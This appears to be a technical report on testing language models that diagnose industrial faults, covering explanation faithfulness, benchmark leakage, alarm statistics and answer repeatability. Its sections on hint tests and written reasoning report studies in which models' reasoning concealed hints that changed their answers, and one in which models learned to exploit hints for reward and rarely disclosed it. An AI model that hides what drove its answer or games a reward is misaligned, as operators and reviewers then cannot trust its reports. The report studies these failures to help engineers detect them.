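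Provenance can still help to expose a false reading. If the ledger includes the transmitter's last calibration date, a reviewer can see how long the transmitter has had to drift. If it includes the heat balance residual, the reviewer can see the conflict between the flow and the temperatures next to the flow reading. Neither gives the true flow, so the crew still needs a measurement that does not depend on the suspect transmitter. If a technician clamps a portable meter to the pipe and reads 120, that reading should go into the ledger as a new entry. The 96 should stay there, marked as superseded, because it explains why the crew considered switching pumps.

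## Testing whether the explanation matches the diagnosis

An evidence ledger records which readings a model cited, but a model can cite a reading that did not affect its answer. In the cooling-water case, the falling flow may have led the model to diagnose a pump fault, or the model may have reached that diagnosis some other way and then generated a suitable justification. An engineer who relies on the next diagnosis needs to know which happened, because a model that was right for a bad reason will probably be wrong when conditions change.

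### Plausible, grounded and faithful

An explanation is plausible if a competent engineer finds it convincing, grounded if the cited evidence supports it, and faithful if it reports what determined the model's answer. Each property can occur without the others. Suppose someone saved the cooling-water trends as "impeller_wear.csv" and the model received the file name along with the data. The answers below and their causes are invented, because nobody could observe the causes directly in a real model.

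| Explanation | What determined the answer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "The impeller is worn, because wear reduces flow at constant speed." | The file name | Plausible only |
| "The transmitter has drifted, because 120 × 8 is 960 and 96 × 8 is 768." | Transmitter drift came first in the prompt's list of faults | Grounded only |
| "The impeller is worn, because the file is called impeller_wear." | The file name | Faithful only |

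The multiplication is the heat balance, which points to the transmitter, but an engineer might well dismiss it as arbitrary arithmetic because the explanation never mentions heat. The answer that cites the file name accurately describes the reason for the diagnosis, but that reason is worthless.

An engineer can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, and whether it is grounded by comparing it with the data, but neither check shows whether it is faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* recommends that operators test whether a diagnosis is logically consistent with its symptoms. For a physics-based tool such as PRO-AID, this test roughly retraces the tool's own logic. For a language model, it shows only that a sound argument for the conclusion exists. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and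 rerunning the model, or examining its internal computation.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Check every number and claim against the data | The report contains an error or an invention | Whether the correct statements influenced the answer |
| Remove the cited evidence | The answer depends on it, if the answer changes | That the model ignored it, if the answer stays the same |
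| Reverse the cited evidence | The answer does not follow the evidence, if it stays the same | That the model used the evidence in the way it described |
| Insert an irrelevant hint | The explanation leaves out something that changed the answer | What explanations leave out when nobody has planted a hint |

### Checking the report against the data

Comparing a report with its data requires no second run. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reports on bearing faults, using a different system from the tool-wear monitor described earlier. A neural network diagnoses the fault from a short vibration signal. It outputs a fault class, an estimate of the fault's characteristic frequency, and the locations of impulses in the signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then turns this record into a maintenance report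 and makes no diagnostic decisions.

The frequency is useful because an engineer can calculate it independently. For damage to the outer ring, it is

f = (n/2) fᵣ (1 − (d/D) cos α)

where n is the number of rolling elements, fᵣ the shaft's rotation frequency, d the ball diameter, D the pitch diameter and α the contact angle. On the larger of two datasets, 0.03% of fault diagnoses were wrong when the network's estimate was within 5 Hz of the theoretical value for the fault it had named. When the gap exceeded 20 Hz, 15.31% were wrong. The check does not cover the 182 faulty samples that the network classed as healthy. All the damage was artificial and all the tests took place in laboratories.

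For the reports, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of instructing the language model on the same 200 records:

| Instruction | Reports with an unsupported claim | Reports with an invented quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 18% | 10% |
| Detailed prompt with rules | 12% | 6% |
| Detailed prompt and one example report | 10% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on example reports | 2% | 0% |

The detailed prompt prohibited unsupported claims, but one report written under it attributed the impulses to a "defect-induced impact source". That claim was unsupported because the network also marks impulses in healthy bearings. Fine-tuning worked better, but finding no invented quantities in 200 reports only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

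All four methods scored 100% on numerical consistency with the record, even though some reports contained invented figures, such as an estimate of remaining useful life. A checker should therefore take each number in the report and look for it in the record. Software that only confirms the recorded values were copied correctly would miss invented numbers.

The researchers call these measures "faithfulness", but they measure what this report calls grounding. A report can correctly state that the frequency supports the diagnosis even though the network does not use its frequency estimate to choose the fault class. When the team trained a version whose frequency estimator received random numbers, the estimates became useless, but classification accuracy fell only from 98.68% to 98.35%. The frequency can corroborate the diagnosis for the engineer, but a report should not present it as the network's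 reason.

### How FaultExplainer's explanations were judged

Khan and colleagues scored FaultExplainer mainly by whether it named the right cause. PCA had detected 11 of the 15 faults, and they asked each model for three possible causes of each detected fault. GPT-4o included the true cause for 6 of the 11 faults, and o1 included it for 9. If the four undetected faults count as failures, the success rates are 40% and 60%.

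They compared the explanations by reading them. For a change in the composition of a feed, they preferred o1's account because it was more logical and quantitative and included the control system's reaction. These qualities make an account more plausible, but the mistaken account of deteriorating reaction kinetics described earlier also included the control system's reaction, in convincing detail.

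Khan and colleagues name two weaknesses, occasional hallucinations and reliance on the variables that PCA selects. Reliance on those variables contributed to the kinetics error, and it can produce a wrong diagnosis even if the explanation is grounded and faithful. A reversal test could help separate the two problems. The kinetics explanation depended on a 43.9% rise in the feed of reactant A. An engineer could change this to a 43.9% fall and check whether the model still attributed the fault to kinetics.

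### Removing or reversing the evidence

A model's answers vary between runs, so a single run before and after a change proves little. If a model blames the flow transmitter and cites the steady motor current, an engineer could run the original prompt 20 times, delete the motor current from it, and run it 20 more times. If the number of answers naming the transmitter drops from 18 to 5, the current influenced the diagnosis. If it drops from 18 to 17, the model may have ignored the current, or the steady downstream temperature may have been enough without it. Deleting both readings would help distinguish these cases.

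For a reversal test, the engineer could lower the current and raise the downstream temperature to 36 °C, to match a real fall in flow to 96. A model that uses these readings should then no longer diagnose a transmitter fault. Both readings need to change together, because otherwise they would contradict each other and the answer would be hard to interpret.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) reports a large removal test on language models that diagnose faults in cloud software, withholding one type of alert at a time. Without metrics, such as memory use, accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Without traces, which record calls between services, accuracy often rose, which shows that evidence can influence a diagnosis and make it worse. When given traces,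 the models tended to concentrate on those calls and overlook other relationships, such as which machine hosted a service.

A related test checks whether the cited evidence also appears during normal operation. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) did this with data from a banking application. The software flagged certain server logs as anomalous in 82–87% of periods without a fault. A signal that appears in 85% of normal periods can be at most 1/0.85 = 1.18 times as common during a fault, so it provides almost no evidence of one. A diagnosis that cited one of these logs would still pass a citation check, because the log exists and the software did flag it.

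### Inserting a hint

To run a hint test on the cooling-water case, an engineer could send the model the same trends twice, first under a neutral file name and then as "impeller_wear.csv". If the model attributes the fault to the impeller much more often under the second name, the file name is influencing the diagnosis. The engineer can then count how many of the explanations mention the file name.

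Researchers have measured this kind of disclosure mostly with exam questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The disclosure rate is

disclosure rate = answers changed by the hint and acknowledging it / answers changed by the hint

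The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for the hint about an earlier conversation. This result is relevant to plants where the model is given its own previous diagnosis at every shift.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A 2025 study at Anthropic found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for disclosure, and the hosted model may have changed. Two judging methods also disagreed on the same professor-hint cases, with one finding disclosure in 53.9% of them and the other in 97.3%. A plant should therefore compare models using its own hints and one fixed judging method, and have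 people check a sample of the judgments.

An operator who sees only the final answer would miss most disclosures of the hint. A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Even the reasoning passages may be misleading. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, cites experiments in which models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

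*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual reading of hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a file name might prompt a model to consider impeller wear, but the model might then base its diagnosis on the readings. The reverse error is also possible, since a model may mention a hint in a final check without having relied on it. An explanation that omits the hint is therefore incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate.

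The wording of the question can also change what an explanation leaves out. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four commercial models business data that contained a correlation but could not establish its cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 91.7–100% of the answers pointed out that the data did not establish the cause, compared with 6.7–18.3% when it asked for practical advice. Adding a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the rate back up to 71.4–100%. Caution was warranted in every scenario, so the experiment cannot show whether the same request would also cast doubt on well-supported conclusions. An engineer can still ask both "What should the crew do?" and "Do these readings establish the cause?" and compare the answers.

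### Failures in written reasoning

A reviewer can also look for errors in the reasoning itself. Riddell and colleagues did this for six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. The models received alerts from two cloud applications and had to give three hypotheses about the fault. In some runs they received all the information at once, and in others they investigated step by step with software tools. The team ran 48,000 simulated scenarios. They then used GPT-5 to search 3,073 of the reasoning records for 16 types of failure, and two of the researchers checked 30 of its assessments.

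| Group | Failure types | Possible equivalent in the cooling-water case |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Not updating beliefs; treating assumed tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition; arithmetic errors | A portable meter reads 120, but the model keeps blaming the pump |
| Diagnostic knowledge | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one specific unit without evidence; arbitrary choice of evidence | The model cites the flow and leaves out the motor current |
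| General reasoning | Invented evidence; wrong order of events; unsupported causal links; insufficient evidence; anchoring on one hypothesis; invalid inference; self-contradiction | The model mentions a vibration alarm that never occurred |

On average, a reasoning record contained about five types of failure. The best model's three hypotheses included the correct location and type of fault in 36% of cases for the smaller application and 9% for the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%.

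The team compared the probability of a correct answer when a given failure was present (p₁) and when it was absent (p₀). Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and not updating beliefs. When any one of these was present, the probability of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower (p₁ − p₀) and more than 45% lower in relative terms (p₁/p₀ below 0.55). This does not prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, since difficult cases could produce both.

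Insufficient evidence, by contrast, appeared slightly more often with correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for three hypotheses, since a model could get one right and then add two weak ones to fill the list. An error in a reasoning record is therefore a good reason to recheck a diagnosis but not enough to reject it.

The numbers should not be applied to a pump or a reactor, because cloud services fail differently from physical equipment and much stronger models are now available. The list of model failures is easier to reuse, because a reviewer can look for anchoring or invented evidence in any diagnosis.

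### Tracing an answer to parts of the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal components. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried this with Gemma-3-1b-it, a Google model with about 1 billion parameters. Lee used GPT-4o to generate 1,304 question-and-answer pairs from documents on boiling water reactors, and fine-tuned Gemma on 80% of them. He then found the six neurons in one late layer whose average output fine-tuning had changed most, set their outputs to zero, and measured how this affected Gemma's answers to the remaining questions.

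BLEU measured how closely the wording of the model's answers matched reference answers. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant but was only 9% of the improvement, so most of the gain did not depend on these neurons. Silencing one of them raised the score slightly, to 0.152.

Lee assigns roles to individual neurons based on a reading of selected answers. For example, Lee assigns "procedural logic" to a neuron whose removal led to a nonsensical answer about switching from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. BLEU scores do not measure whether an answer is true, and the questions tested knowledge of documents, not diagnosis from plant data. Lee suggests that operators could eventually see which groups of neurons are active behind a recommendation, but the experiment is far from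 supporting such a display because it did not trace any single conclusion to its cause. Outsiders can apply the method only to models whose weights they can download.

### Written reasoning as an audit record

A model's written reasoning is generated text and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Some developers nevertheless treat it as a record of that process. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has its model output a reasoning trace that "explicitly records the inference process".

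Such an account can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help with monitoring without mirroring the internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters. If the reasoning mentions "impeller_wear.csv", a reviewer has found a serious defect that might not have been visible in the final answer. Software could help sort through large numbers of records. *OpsLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between an automatic scorer and two human experts on 200 reasoning chains. However, that scorer reproduces the experts' opinion of the reasoning and cannot determine whether the reasoning produced the answer.

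The main objection is that reasoning without visible problems creates unwarranted trust. In the 2025 Anthropic study, models sometimes learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score and then disclosed this less than 2% of the time, so a reviewer would have found almost nothing wrong in those records. A fluent explanation may also make an operator less likely to check the diagnosis.

The evidence supports using written reasoning to find problems but not to rule them out. A plant should therefore store the full reasoning for reviewers and investigators, but should not accept a diagnosis because its reasoning reads well. The operator's screen is better used to show the measurements and a check that could prove the diagnosis wrong. In the cooling-water case, that check is to compare the transmitter with a portable meter, which gives the same result whatever the model's reason for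 blaming the pump.

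## Testing accuracy on cases that resemble the plant

Engineers can check whether one diagnosis was right with a portable meter. To estimate how often a model is right, they need many cases that have confirmed causes and resemble the ones the plant will produce. Published accuracy figures often come from much easier cases.

### Choosing the cases

A useful test set contains at least five kinds of case, shown here for the cooling-water system.

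| Kind of case | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single fault | The impeller wears, so the flow and the motor current fall and the water leaves warmer | The model misses the fault or names another one |
| Normal operation | An operator throttles the valve on a cold night | The model reports a fault |
| Sensor failure | The flow transmitter drifts | The model blames the pump |
| Combined faults | The impeller is worn and the transmitter has drifted | The model finds one fault and overlooks the other |
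| Unfamiliar condition | The site fits a variable-speed drive that no earlier case includes | The model names a familiar fault when "unknown" would be right |

Each test case should have a known cause, either confirmed by inspection or calibration or injected as a fault in a simulator. A work order alone is not enough, because it may only repeat the crew's guess. The model should also receive only the information that was available when the fault was being diagnosed. If its retrieval system can find a work order written after the repair, the model can copy the answer.

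Engineers need a separate set of cases for trying out prompts. If they compare ten wordings on the final test cases and keep the best, part of that wording's score will be luck.

### Splitting the data by machine or run

Monitoring software usually cuts a recording into short windows. Neighbouring windows come from the same machine at almost the same moment, so they are nearly identical. If one is used for training and the next for testing, a model can get the answer right by recognising the recording.

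The clearest evidence comes from Case Western Reserve University's bearing data, a standard test for fault classifiers. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the university produced the data. Experimenters used electrical discharges to cut pits, 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch across, into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They then ran each bearing in a motor at four loads and recorded about ten seconds of vibration each time.

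Many researchers split these recordings by load, which puts the same damaged bearing in both the training and test data. Rosa and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which neural networks reached 95% accuracy with this split. When Hendriks and colleagues split the recordings by pit size instead, so that no damaged bearing appeared in both sets, accuracy fell to 53%.

Part of that fall could have come from training the networks on fewer bearings and testing them on unfamiliar pit sizes. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled out the effect of fewer training bearings by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. The model did worse on bearings it had not seen, a difference they attribute to leakage between training and test data. They also cite a review that found designs open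 to this bias in 40 of 41 studies using the Case Western data.

Even with a careful split, success on this dataset is limited evidence that a model would work in a plant. The damage is artificial, no bearing has more than one fault, and ten-second recordings cannot show wear developing over months. The dataset also has only one pair of healthy bearings, so training on that pair leaves no other healthy bearings to test the model on. Rosa and colleagues avoided this by keeping the healthy pair for testing and having the model decide separately whether each type of damage was present. This also lets the model report combined faults, which it could not do if it had to choose one answer from a list.

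A language model used as supplied has not been trained on the plant's recordings, but fine-tuning, prompt examples or retrieved records can still expose it to the test cases. Damarla and Zhu split their 2,667 questions about failures and sensors at random, and their fine-tuned model answered 88% of the test questions correctly. A search method with no language model scored 73% by comparing each answer option with similar training questions, so many of the answers could be found from the training set. When Damarla and Zhu reworded the questions and shuffled the options, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 43%. Some altered questions had several correct answers, so rewording may not explain the whole drop.

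The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the plant will use the model. If the model will diagnose pumps that were not in its training data, all data from a given pump should go in the same set. If it will monitor a single pump for years, engineers can keep each run within one set and test on later runs.

### Cases the model may have seen in training

A language model tested on the Tennessee Eastman process may recognise a pattern of symptoms from its training text. The risk is especially high for this simulated plant because its description has been public since 1993 and thousands of papers discuss its 20 programmed disturbances. Of these, 15 have a published cause, such as a step change in a feed or a sticking valve. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measured variables and 12 that a controller can adjust.

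None of the 15 described disturbances is a sensor failure, so a perfect score would not show that a model can tell a drifting transmitter from a failing pump. The standard tests also introduce one disturbance at a time, in one plant. With only 15 cases, estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. In the FaultExplainer study, the o1 model got 9 of 15 correct, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 32% to 84%, even if those faults were a random sample of all faults.

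The best protection against a model recalling published cases is to test it on unpublished ones, from the plant's own records or from new simulator runs with different settings. If engineers have to use public cases, they can rename the variables, change the units and remove the dataset's name. A large drop in accuracy after these changes would suggest the model had relied on recall, though unfamiliar names could also make the task harder.

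Removing the evidence, as in a faithfulness test, can also reveal when a model is recalling an answer. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial robots, replaced sensor data with uninformative signals to find questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. A plant can do the same with its own cases. If a model still names the right fault without the real readings, its score on that case doesn't measure its ability to diagnose faults. When the model runs on a vendor's servers, the plant should also ensure that the vendor cannot train on the test cases.

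### FactoryBench: reading signals from robots

*FactoryBench* contains 69,691 questions based on about 15,000 recordings of robot arms doing tasks such as driving screws. In the recordings made for the project, researchers injected 27 kinds of fault, including collisions and wrong settings. The questions have four levels:

1. What is the robot doing?
2. What will happen after a given event, or which fault is present?
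3. What would have happened if a fault had occurred earlier?
4. What is wrong, and how should someone fix it?

Fixed rules score the first three levels and correct for guessing. If s is the raw score and E the score expected from guessing, the corrected score is (s − E)/(1 − E). A model that answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly scores (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 33%. At the fourth level, three language models grade each written answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median is the score for that answer. The levels use different scales, so the last column below cannot be compared with the others.

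| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 14.6% | 45.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% | 4.9% | 20.6% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.3% | 5.8% | 17.1% | 17.8% |
| Linear fit or random guess | 4.3% | −0.2% | 6.2% | not tested |

Mistral Large 3 and the small Qwen3-4B were also tested, but neither led at any level. The scores come from a balanced subset of 3,000 questions. Level 3 scores are somewhat inflated because, on one type of question, simply continuing the recent trend often counts as correct.

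The questions at the first two levels can be answered, despite the models' low scores. A robotics expert with ordinary software tools scored 96% and 98% before correction on a sample of them, compared with 71% and 66% for the best model. But at level 3 the expert scored only 62.5% and did not beat the best models.

On the troubleshooting questions, GPT-5.1 did best on faults that produce a sudden force, such as a collision with a rigid object (0.67 out of 1), and scored zero on a missing screw, a loosening screw and an unstable platform. It correctly reported "no anomaly" in only 14% of the normal recordings. When the problem was one wrong setting, it typically listed 8 to 12 general tuning suggestions, and only one of its 143 answers earned full marks.

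In a plant, subtle faults may matter more than collisions, which people notice anyway. FactoryBench's faults are sudden and occur one at a time, which probably makes diagnosis look easier than it is. However, level 4 may make it look harder, because it also tests whether a model remembers the manufacturer's repair procedures, which a plant could put in the prompt.

### DiagnosticIQ: choosing an action after an alarm

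*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the likely cause of an alarm, or the right maintenance action, from the conditions that triggered it. In one example, a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The correct option is that an oil heater could be using the power.

The team generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that experts had written for 16 types of equipment, mostly in buildings. They tested 29 language models on these questions. Averaged across equipment types, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions, compared with 56% for the models. However, none of the nine had the specialist certifications that the rule authors held.

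The lead over the practitioners is less reassuring when the questions change. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell to 59.8% with ten options instead of four. When the team reworded the ten-option questions and shuffled the options, the model answered both versions correctly only 48% of the time.

In another test, De Silva and colleagues reversed every comparison, so that "above 80 °F" became "below 80 °F", and added "None of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the new answer 21% of the time and the original answer 63%. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models recognise the form of a rule more than they evaluate its conditions. They checked the reversed questions by hand, but an answer such as "the sensor needs calibration" can fit many abnormal readings, so the 63% may overstate how often the model failed to evaluate the conditions.

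All 29 models got the same 144 of 5,180 questions wrong. These were "selection" questions, which ask for the most relevant cause or action. Computer-room air conditioners were the subject of 32 of the 144, but of only 280 of the 5,180. In a sample of these, De Silva and colleagues found conditions that depended on the order of events, faults that caused other faults, and wrong options worded much like the right one.

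Some of the 144 questions may also have questionable answer keys. In one published question about a pump, an expert reviewer suspected a drive in manual mode or a control failure, but neither was among the four options. An engineer who finds a question that every model fails should therefore check the answer key before concluding that the models are wrong.

Stronger models have appeared since both benchmarks were published, so the reported scores may be below what current models can achieve. Engineers at a plant can still use the same methods to test any model they are considering, by adding options, rewording cases and reversing readings.

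### Hitachi's comparison of inputs and model arrangements

Lee and colleagues at Hitachi compared ways of presenting sensor data to language models. They used ten days of simulated hourly data containing three faults that sometimes overlapped. The models received the raw readings, summary statistics such as the mean and trend, or both. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were true, and recall is the share of faulty hours that raised an alarm. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

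| Input to GPT-4.1-nano | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Raw readings | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 |
| No language model, simple statistical rules | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that summaries made this model raise more alarms, on data where alarms were usually right. It does not show that summaries improve diagnosis, although the paper concludes that they work best. Judging by the scores, about 73% of the hours were faulty, so a program that raised an alarm every hour would have a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84, the same as the best language-model setup. With summaries, the model recognised almost none of the normal hours. In the raw-data setup with the lowest recall, it recognised between a fifth and a quarter of them.

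The team also compared using one model to look for all three faults with using a separate model for each. With GPT-4o, the separate models found more of the faults (recall of 0.94–0.95, up from 0.71–0.76), but accuracy fell from 67–69% to 55–56% because they also reported more faults that were absent. F1 was almost unchanged, at 0.59 compared with 0.56–0.58. Which setup is better depends on whether the plant can tolerate more false alarms to catch more faults.

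In a separate 20-day simulation, a blocked filter recurred several times. Feeding the correct labels back after each cycle did not help, and accuracy mostly declined. When a long period without faults began, most setups kept reporting faults, so their accuracy was close to zero. GPT-4o with raw data recovered to 100% but then missed the final fault, and it may have been repeating the recent labels. Engineers who feed past diagnoses back to a model should therefore test it on a long normal period followed by a new fault.

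### How many alarms are true

Most plants have far fewer faulty hours than Hitachi's simulation, and this changes what an alarm means. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of normal windows that a model correctly calls normal. Suppose both are 95% and 1% of windows contain a fault. Out of 10,000 windows:

- 100 contain a fault, and the model detects 95 of them.
- 9,900 are normal, and the model raises a false alarm in 495 of them.

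Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are true. In general,

share of true alarms = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the share of windows with a fault. With p at 73%, as in Hitachi's data, the same model's alarms would be true 98% of the time.

False alarms come almost entirely from the normal windows, so specificity matters most. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are true only from 16% to 17%, whereas raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 49%. A test set with equal numbers of faulty and normal cases can measure both rates, but engineers need to recalculate the share of true alarms using the plant's fault rate. They also need enough normal cases to distinguish 95% specificity from 99%.

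With one window every five minutes, a specificity of 95% would produce about 14 false alarms a day. An operator who receives that many may start to ignore them.

### How many cases a test needs

A model that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

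(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An error-free test of 150 cases therefore shows that the error rate is at most about 2%. Showing that it is at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free cases, or about 4,700 cases if the model makes one error.

These figures assume independent cases. DiagnosticIQ shows how much that matters, because a model that answered one question from a rule correctly usually answered the others correctly too. De Silva and colleagues estimated the effective number of cases as

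effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of questions, m is the average number per rule and ρ measures how similar the results are within a rule. With N = 5,180, m ≈ 45 and ρ ≈ 0.9, the questions are worth only about 130 independent ones. On that basis, the difference between the top two models could easily be chance (p = 0.51).

The same formula works for windows from a recording. Suppose a model makes no errors on 3,000 windows taken from 30 runs of 100 windows each. If ρ is again 0.9, the windows are equivalent to about 33 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 9% instead of 0.1%. Engineers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no errors, so they would have to estimate it from similar data. A supplier who reports thousands of test windows should also state how many machines and separate faults they came from.

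### Reporting results by fault and severity

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on the fault that matters most. Vieira and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a missed fault and a false alarm equally, and that a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. If 1% of windows are faulty, a program that always answers "normal" is 99% accurate but detects no faults.

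Here are invented results for the cooling-water system, with 1,000 independent cases:

| Actual condition | Severity if missed | Correct diagnoses | 95% upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 693 of 700 | 2% |
| Impeller wear | Low | 137 of 140 | 5% |
| Transmitter drift | Medium | 144 of 150 | 8% |
| Exchanger leak that releases process fluid | High | 4 of 10 | 85% |

Overall accuracy is 97.8%, but the model misdiagnosed six of the ten leaks. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate of each row, is 83%. It gives the leaks more weight, but readers still cannot tell from it that the model usually gets them wrong. Engineers should therefore set a pass mark for each severity level before the test, and a good result on impeller wear should not make up for a poor one on leaks.

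The report should also list the wrong answers the model gave. If the model called a leak "impeller wear", a crew would at least go to the equipment, but if it called the leak "normal", they might not go until the fluid had spread.

De Silva and colleagues found a milder example of this problem when they estimated the savings from each model's correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimated savings because it did better on the more valuable rules.

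Rare, severe faults are also the hardest to test. Few plants will ever record ten exchanger leaks, and even ten correct diagnoses out of ten would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Simulated leaks can add cases, but they should have their own row in the table because they show only how the model handles leaks as the simulator represents them.

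## Measuring repeatability and confidence, and deciding when to abstain

A test set gives a model's error rate over many cases, but an operator has to decide about one diagnosis at a time. A number beside that diagnosis, such as "pump fault, 90%", helps, but it can mean several things, only one of which is the chance that the diagnosis is right.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

In this invented example, an engineer sends the cooling-water trends to a model 20 times with the same prompt and settings. The model identifies the pump as the cause in 14 answers, the flow transmitter in five and the valve in one, and gives its confidence as 90% every time. The site also has records of 50 earlier cases in which a similar majority of answers identified the pump, and inspectors found a pump fault in 30 of them.

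| Quantity | How the engineer gets it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical calls | Share of pairs of calls that name different faults | 47% |
| Stated confidence | The figure in the model's answer | 90% |
| Agreement among samples | Share of calls that name the most common fault | 70% |
| Probability of being right | Confirmed causes in many similar cases | 60% |

The first three take a few minutes and require no knowledge of the pump. The last one requires confirmed causes, so people are tempted to use one of the others instead. In this case the transmitter has drifted, so the majority is wrong. This is consistent with the 60%, which is an average over similar cases.

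Twenty calls also give only a rough estimate of agreement. If 14 of the 20 agree, the long-run share could plausibly be between 46% and 88%.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should not change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to the way servers group requests.

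Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. This can shift the scores for the next token very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer is generated from that choice.

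The company sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the calculation routines with ones that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original routines.

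Fixing the random seed does not guarantee repeatable output either, because it makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but has no effect on differences in rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* therefore measures the ordinary variation by making a second, identical call for every case.

A plant that runs its own server can get identical answers by installing the special routines. Engineers can then reproduce the answer an operator received, which makes an investigation easier.

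### When all 20 answers are wrong

Now suppose the software summarises the cooling-water data for the model and leaves out the motor current and the downstream temperature. The model receives only a 20% fall in flow at constant pump speed, and it identifies the pump as the cause in all 20 answers. The engineer can conclude that the model would give this answer at least 86% of the time. But the prompt contained nothing that could have pointed to the transmitter, so every run produced the same wrong answer, and another 100 runs would provide no further information about the pump.

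*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness. In a graduate computer-science course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question and setting. Agreement had a weak positive correlation with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On a set of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

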